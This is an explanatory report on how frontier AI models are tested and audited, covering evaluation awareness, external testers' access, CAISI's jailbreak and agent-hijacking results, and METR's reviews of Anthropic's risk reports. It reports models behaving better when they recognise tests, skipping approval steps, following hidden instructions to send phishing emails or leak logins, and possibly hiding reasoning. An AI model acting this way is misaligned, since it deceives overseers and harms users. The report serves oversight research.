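A low score is not reassuring either. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was in a fictional scenario designed to test it, and the researchers attributed its 17% score to weaker reasoning rather than principle. The problem is not specific to Chinese models, since a Claude model scored highest. It matters, though, for China's pre-launch security assessments, which assume that a model will behave the same way after launch.

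Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also understate how well it can recognise a test. The UK institute built unusually realistic scenarios for Mythos 5, and the model never mentioned being tested when it started a task from the beginning. Yet when the testers showed it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, it identified the real one 84% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The institute therefore warned that good behaviour in its tests might not carry over to real use.

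To get around the model's silence, Anthropic used two methods of reading its internal activity and also asked the model directly how likely it was that a conversation was a test. All three showed high awareness of being tested but agreed only weakly with one another, so they may measure different things or contain a lot of error.

Anthropic then suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested, using 200 scenarios chosen partly because the model often remarked in them that it was being tested. Suppressing one of these patterns made the model talk about tests less and misbehave somewhat more, mainly by accepting claims of authority it couldn't verify and by skipping approval steps. Its willingness to help with weapons stayed very low. Suppressing unrelated patterns as a control sometimes increased misbehaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may have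 come from the interference itself. The experiment suggests that the published scores make the model look slightly better behaved than it is, at least in scenarios like these.

Anthropic remains fairly confident that it would detect a major problem. Its best argument is that earlier Claude models have behaved in real use much as the tests predicted. This is direct evidence about whether tests predict real behavior, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt, but it relies on Anthropic's own monitoring. It is weakest for rare, high-stakes situations, where a failure would matter most. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not yet have a reliable supply of real transcripts from such situations to compare with its tests.

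## Outside testing before and after release

Most of the results in a system card come from the company that built the model. When outsiders run tests, readers don't have to rely entirely on the company's methods, though the testers may still need the company to give them access to the model and permission to publish. Outsiders can also test a model after release without asking anyone, which matters most when the company has published no safety results.

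### How a test before release works

The company usually begins by choosing the testers. OpenAI described its choices for GPT-5.5 in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the AI Safety Index. It worked with two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, and with private groups. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and deliberate underperformance. Gray Swan and FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks.

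METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI can work on its own, had early access to the model but chose not to evaluate it directly. It lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. A well-known tester can therefore be missing from a card for harmless reasons.

Government testers have to be selective too. In an early account of its work, the UK institute AISI said it had focused its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but weaker models can also have poor safeguards.

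OpenAI requires its outside testers to keep pre-release results confidential unless it approves publication. It gives them free use of the model and offers to pay all of them, though some decline payment. OpenAI says payment never depends on the findings.

Next, the testers get access to the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints and the final release candidate. The deepest access was to a version without refusal training, and testers could read the model's written reasoning if they needed to. OpenAI also gave the UK institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content, which helped the institute look for weak points.

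OpenAI gave testers a higher usage limit than its customers get, but the limit still matters because rare failures take many attempts to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average, a tester with 1,000 tries has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it at all, and needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance.

The company may be able to see the testers' questions during testing. Keeping those questions and training on them would contaminate later tests. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it doesn't log testers' questions or the model's answers, although some testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers not to retain this data when technically possible.

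Finally, the company reviews what the testers want to publish. OpenAI lets anyone test the released model and publish freely, but testers need its approval to publish findings from before the release. After one such review, METR wrote that it had not changed its "conclusions, takeaways or tone". OpenAI also includes excerpts or summaries of testers' findings in its system cards, where it has the final say on the content. Some findings, including some from the two government institutes, stay private because the testers prefer it.

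### What four companies arranged

The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for the flagship models of the four highest-ranked companies:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Muse Spark (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main testers | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, and four organisations on biosecurity |
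| Subjects | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | Cyberattacks, biology, scheming | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, deception, cyberattacks, biosecurity |
| Deepest access | Pre-release checkpoints, with written reasoning | Helpful-only model | Model with its safety filters off | Helpful-only model |
| Longest continuous access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
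| Usage limits | Not stated | Higher than customers', but capped | Higher than customers' where needed, but capped | Higher than customers', but capped |
| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all | Yes | Not stated |
| Who publishes | Testers, after company review; the company also summarises | Testers, after company review for pre-release work; the company also summarises | The company summarises | The company summarises at least Apollo's findings |
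| Tests finished before wide use by staff? | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta left several survey questions blank, so "not stated" means only that the institute found no answer. Anthropic may have given its testers generous terms, but readers can't tell how much to trust a clean result without knowing how long the testers had.

The number of outside testers is a poor guide to how independent the testing was. Meta named eight organisations, but the four that worked on biosecurity also helped it plan experiments and interpret results, which is closer to consultancy than to independent testing. Meta bought 49% of another, Scale AI, in 2025.

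The institute's expert graders saw payment by developers, including Google and OpenAI, as a limit on testers' independence. Both companies say they never make payment depend on the conclusions. That rules out the most direct pressure, but a firm that wants to be hired for the next model still has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. Specialist testing is expensive, though, and a ban on payment would leave most of the work to governments and charities. OpenAI reported that CAISI, the UK institute and METR had no financial ties to it, so their findings are the best check on whether paid testers are too lenient.

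OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended after many of its staff had started using the model, so the results could inform the decision to release it to the public but not the decision to let staff use it. The institute's summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but the institute's table shows that Meta reported finishing its outside tests first.

The other five companies in the index reported much less. xAI did not specify any outside testing in its Grok 4.1 card, and the institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai said in the survey that it had not commissioned any, which is more useful to customers than not addressing the question.

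### What deeper access lets a tester find

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels for describing what a company gives its testers. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and time, and includes everything in the level below:

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can find | When it fits |
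|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, the option to switch off filters; basic facts about training topics and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and some dangerous abilities | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Retraining on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind the model's answers, the filters' responses; the company's test methods in detail | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss, with more precise estimates, and weak points in the safeguards | Large gains in ability |
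| AL3 | The model's internal activity and full control over retraining; full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour, possible deliberate underperformance, and errors in the company's reported results | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

The probabilities in AL2 let a tester estimate from a single response how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Without them, the tester has to ask the question many times and count the correct answers. Getting more precise results from fewer questions would partly make up for a short test or a tight usage limit.

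A developer's helpful-only version of a model may not reveal the full extent of a dangerous ability. Testers who can retrain the model on relevant data can estimate that extent better, which is especially useful if customers will also be able to retrain it.

At AL3, testers can look for signs that a model knows an answer but withholds it. Researchers have shown that such methods are useful on open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying them on a closed one. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies could report two kinds of access deeper than a helpful-only model, the ability to retrain the model and direct access to its internals. OpenAI, Google and Meta, the three companies that answered the question, chose neither.

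The most common shortfall is time. Even the longest access that OpenAI and Google reported, two to three weeks, is only 10 to 15 business days, which is less than the AL1 minimum. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually apply existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Finding no problems in such a short test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than finding problems is of danger.

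The main objection to deeper access is security. A tester could leak a method for bypassing the filters, use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, or carry trade secrets to a rival that hires the same firm. Even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design. Longer tests also take staff time and can delay a launch, and the model may change during the test.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage the security risk by keeping the model on their own servers, using temporary accounts and logs, or having testers work on site, as other industries do. They think leading companies could offer AL2 now but describe AL3 as experimental. Offering AL2 now seems reasonable, since companies have already given some outsiders parts of it, such as the ability to retrain models and see their probabilities. The case for AL3 is less settled because tools for protecting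 secrets during such tests are still slow and awkward at this scale.

### The EU Code's rule and its exceptions

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to have independent external evaluators test a model before it goes on the European market, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must be experts in the relevant danger, have experience testing models, and keep information secure. The company must give them enough access, information, time and computing power, and may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without their permission.

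A company can skip the outside test in two cases:

- The new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment.
- The company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not find qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, but the company decides whether the first applies, partly using its own quick benchmarks. The shortage behind the second is real, as METR's decision on GPT-5.5 shows, but a company could make a shortage worse by offering poor terms or a rushed schedule.

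Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to phrases in the Code, with AL1 as "best practice" and AL2 as "the state of the art". They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, so a company could sign it and still disagree about what access it must provide. Signing is voluntary, but EU regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign.

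The Code also covers the period after release. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. That limit is generous to companies, since Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon after only about seven weeks.

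Companies also pay outsiders to look for faults through "bug bounties", but these programmes often restrict what the finders can publish. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology questions for GPT-5.5, and participants had to keep all findings confidential. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works broadly, also under a confidentiality agreement. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects advance notice. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but not the model's behaviour, such as Grok giving dangerous answers.

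### Testing a model without the company's help

If a company publishes its model's weights, outsiders can test the model without a contract. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models this way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

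CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents in a simulated environment, with hidden instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over the user's login details.

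For an open-weight model, the result on hijacking may matter more than the one on jailbreaks. A criminal who downloads the model can retrain it to remove the refusals, so resistance to jailbreaks stops only people who don't do this. But an honest user who runs the model as an agent wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove that protection.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that its abilities were about eight months behind the leading models. To compare models that took different tests, the centre uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

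*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI fits these values to all the results together and reports ability on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. The method combines many benchmarks into one number, so it can hide that a model is strong in one subject and weak in another.

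### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how outside testing can fill some of the gaps left by a missing card. Z.ai released the open-weight model on June 16, 2026 and reported its own coding scores, but none for cyberattacks, agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI published results on all three in July.

The centre downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using the settings that Z.ai recommended. To check that it had set up the model correctly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose outer safeguards it had switched off:

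| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on flaws in Chrome's code | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |

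CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyberattacks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The two software tests show why a private benchmark is useful. GLM-5.2 was less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A likely reason is contamination of the public test, though the two benchmarks also test different skills. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. However, outsiders can't check a private benchmark for mistakes, so they have to trust CAISI instead of Z.ai.

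CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American ones.

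CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The centre did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It tested the American models with their public filters and GLM-5.2 with none, as a company running its own copy would use it. Customers of Z.ai's online service may get different results.

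Even so, CAISI covered three subjects on which Z.ai had published nothing. Outsiders can thus supply much of what a missing card would have contained for an open-weight model, but only after people have downloaded it. For a closed model without a card, outsiders can test only the public version, where filters and usage limits may hide what the model can do.

### Tests by Chinese organisations

Chinese organisations also test Chinese models, but the public often can't see which model did badly. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models, apparently for the safety of their coding abilities. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine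 as medium and two as high.

CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so a business choosing between the three companies learns that two of the 15 were high risk, but not which two. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when attackers tried to provoke it, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT was more specific in a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They named DeepSeek R1 and reported that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. This shows that a model's written reasoning can include material that a check of its final answers would miss.

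For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Registered companies cooperate with CAICT, which could make the tests more thorough. But a company that expects a bad result may not register, so readers will learn little about unregistered models from the certificates.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to its newsletter, AI Safety in China, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may use different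 methods, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the models became several times more dangerous. The first-quarter trend is still useful, because a single overall score would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of risk.

### What outsiders cannot find out, and whose interests they serve

Outside tests can show what a model does, including its abilities, its refusals and how easily an attacker can misuse it, but they show little about how the company behaved. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can't tell what data it was trained on, how Z.ai's staff used it before release, or whether Z.ai ran a biology test and dropped the result. A tester can find the same danger independently but can't tell whether the company already knew about it. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies hand over data breakdowns and full internal test reports at AL3.

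A government that tests a rival country's models may have interests of its own. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The announcement included no matching test of whether the models repeated misleading claims by the American government.

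These interests are more likely to affect which models CAISI compares and what it publishes than to make its measurements wrong. For GLM-5.2, CAISI described its methods in detail, used several public benchmarks that others can run, and reported strengths as well as weaknesses. OpenAI decides what its own system cards say about CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5, while CAISI publishes its findings on Chinese models itself. CAICT likewise withholds the names of most of the Chinese models it criticises.

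These comparisons also depend on which American models are chosen. In its safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI used American models only from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the highest overall scores in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute also collected results from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on a benchmark of attacks on AI agents where lower scores are better. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.9, far worse than GPT-5.5 at 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.5, which supports CAISI's general finding about DeepSeek. But xAI's Grok 4.3, an American model, scored 90.1, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.0, only slightly better than Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 75.8.

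## Independent audit of a company's safety claims

External testers run their own tests on a model, while an auditor checks the company's tests, the records behind them, and the reasoning that led from the results to a decision. With access to those records, an auditor can find out whether the company dropped a bad result or its staff warned against a release.

One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether independent reviewers have checked a company's evaluations of its flagship model. In the July 2026 edition, none of the nine companies reported such a review. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. It recommended that Google DeepMind set up an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its safety framework.

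The finding concerns individual models, so it doesn't rule out reviews of a company's other models. The non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's risk analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and May, but Anthropic's flagship was Opus 4.7 by June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### What an auditor would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They argue that publishing more documents can't replace this work, because many important details are legitimately secret and only experts can interpret them.

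The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- Misuse, such as cyberattacks.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal or gives false medical information.
- Poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or its users' data.
- Wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

xAI reported that its filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge. An outside tester with access to the filter could send it new requests and count the misses. An auditor would ask how xAI chose its test requests, whether it left out results from other sets, and whether customers' requests still pass through the same filter.

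Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because risk also comes from its computing hardware and from how its staff make decisions. A model can cause harm without going on sale, as an OpenAI model did when it breached Hugging Face. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's August report, covers two problems that a tester who only sent questions to the finished model would be unlikely to discover. In one instance, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Training also put grading pressure on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking.

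An auditor would need access to the model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff, and information on how the company divides its computing power. The auditor could use the computing information to check, for instance, whether the company gave its safety tests the resources it claimed. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise it.

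The auditor should choose its own measures instead of approving ones the company picked. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These levels are separate from the three levels of access (AL1 to AL3) that Charnock and colleagues proposed for testers.

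| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can support | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all leading AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | A broader judgement of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge |
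| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible | Confidence that the company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The depth of an audit matters most when the auditor finds nothing wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 companies hide a damaging result. An audit that relies heavily on the company's own documents might catch 20 of them. The other 80 would pass along with the 900 honest companies, so about 8% of the companies that passed would be hiding something. If a deeper audit caught 80 of the 100, the figure would fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a reader who learns only that a company "passed an audit" can't tell which kind of audit it passed.

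Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, including Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in demand for audits. They also admit that audits in the upper half of their scale don't exist yet. They therefore recommend only that most developers do what the best already do.

### What auditors should disclose about themselves

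Readers also need information about the auditor. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that every evaluation report should explain who the auditors are, what they covered, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The paper found that most existing reports left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model.

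These details can change how much weight a conclusion deserves. "We found no serious problems" is much stronger evidence from a team that spent three months reading internal records than from one that spent a week with a document the company wrote. METR's reviews of Anthropic include much of this information, so readers can compare them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic before October 2026

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its draft, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

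METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and again saw the unredacted text. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which could weaken the alignment tests that Anthropic's case partly relied on.

The May review covered a different risk, that AI could take over AI research and make progress too fast to control. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited the reviewers' earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on. The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

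Both times, METR reviewed Anthropic's original text and then a version that reflected changes Anthropic expected to make. Outside review can improve a company's document as well as assess it. METR published both versions of each review and explained the differences in an appendix.

| Date of review | Subject | What METR saw | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Evaluation awareness may weaken the evidence |
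| May 2026 | Automated AI research, Opus 4.6 | Report and non-public evidence | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models up to July 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated AI research, models up to July 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Risk low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

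### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic set out its argument on misalignment more formally than the other two. Anthropic built this argument from eight numbered claims, including:

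- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Harm from the misalignment it already knows about is likely to be low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely".
- If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

This structure lets a reviewer accept one claim and reject another. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count as independent because Anthropic trained Claude.

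*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, is METR's assessment of that section's argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made only minor changes, which did not affect its conclusions.

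METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models low as of July. But METR based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

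The reasons matter because they affect how long the conclusion will last. Suppose the risk from a model is the chance that it is misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, times the chance that the safeguards fail. Two people can reach the same total in very different ways:

| | Misaligned | Able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
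| Person who trusts the training and safeguards | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| Person who relies on the model's limits | 30% | 5% | 70% | about 1% |

If the next model is much more capable and the middle figure is 50% for both people, the total stays at 1% for the first person but rises to about 10% for the second. These figures are invented, but METR's agreement with Anthropic was closer to the second kind. A headline reporting that an independent reviewer agreed the risk was low would leave this out.

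The public version of Anthropic's report also left out some examples that METR read in the internal version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders read the unredacted text. Readers of the public report still can't examine the examples and have to take METR's word for how serious they are.

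The review was also limited, and was closer to a peer review of a scientific paper than to an audit of the laboratory. METR read what Anthropic had written but did not have the deeper access that Anthropic later promised to independent evaluators. Such a reviewer can find gaps in an argument, and sometimes damaging facts that the company has included, but can't easily discover what the company left out of its internal report.

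### What deeper access added in November

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5. This time, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR worked with the data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees.

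METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An accompanying report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, having made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI in research. In May, it had accused Anthropic of overlooking that possibility.

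METR's estimate sounds very similar to the threshold in the Mythos Preview card, which is two years of progress compressed into one, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic met that threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the August report, benchmarks are only one measure of progress, and METR noted that the company might have understated its earlier progress. The speed-up may also not extend to messier work that is hard to grade, and METR's team disagreed about some of these points.

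METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. This compromise is useful because readers at least know where the gaps are, but the redactions still kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the heavy redaction "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended it on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Only the second reason concerns safety, and because McCandlish gave the two together, readers can't tell which omissions protect the public and which protect the company.

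The two autumn reviews covered different dangers, so the contrast between them may not be due to access. But METR could not have estimated the speed of Anthropic's unreleased research from a written report alone.

### The audit rule in Illinois

METR reviewed these reports with Anthropic's permission, but Illinois has passed a law that makes a yearly independent audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind with this requirement.

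The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later. As of December 2026, no company has had to undergo an audit under the law. The requirement applies to companies that develop leading models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

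Illinois also requires companies to publish a safety framework, as California and New York do. According to a commentary by the law firm Akerman, those two states lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois rule as part of a broader move from documents that companies write themselves to outside verification.

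The audit is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose because it checks only whether a company followed its own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI correctly applied its 30-point threshold for GPT-5.5's biochemistry score, but would have no reason to object to how high the threshold is.

Checking compliance is still worthwhile. Companies have missed their own deadlines for safety documents, and outsiders usually can't see whether staff carried out the internal steps promised in a framework. Auditing promises also requires less agreement about what good safety practice is. However, companies may respond by making their frameworks vaguer, since it is hard for an auditor to show that a company broke a vague promise.

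A state legislative summary on BillTrack50 lists requirements for the auditor's access and for the reporting, retention and publication of the results. The audit's value will depend on the details of these rules and how firmly the state enforces them. An auditor should have no financial stake in the developer, its pay should not depend on the outcome, and it should see unredacted records. Otherwise a company could meet the yearly requirement by hiring a friendly auditor and showing it only selected documents. The developer also hires the auditor and can replace it, which raises the question of how independent any auditor can be.

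### Money, access and independence

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator and will pay it directly. Accenture was already Anthropic's commercial partner under a December 2025 deal that includes a shared business group.

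A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Their objection is sound even if Accenture's staff are scrupulous. A firm with a valuable partnership risks losing more than the evaluation fee if its report is damaging, and outsiders can't tell whether a mild report reflects good safety practice or caution about the partnership. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

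METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free access to their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not all of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

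The strongest criticism is about authority. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and unless reviewers keep the right to announce a veto, the public may never learn how many reviews a company has blocked. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

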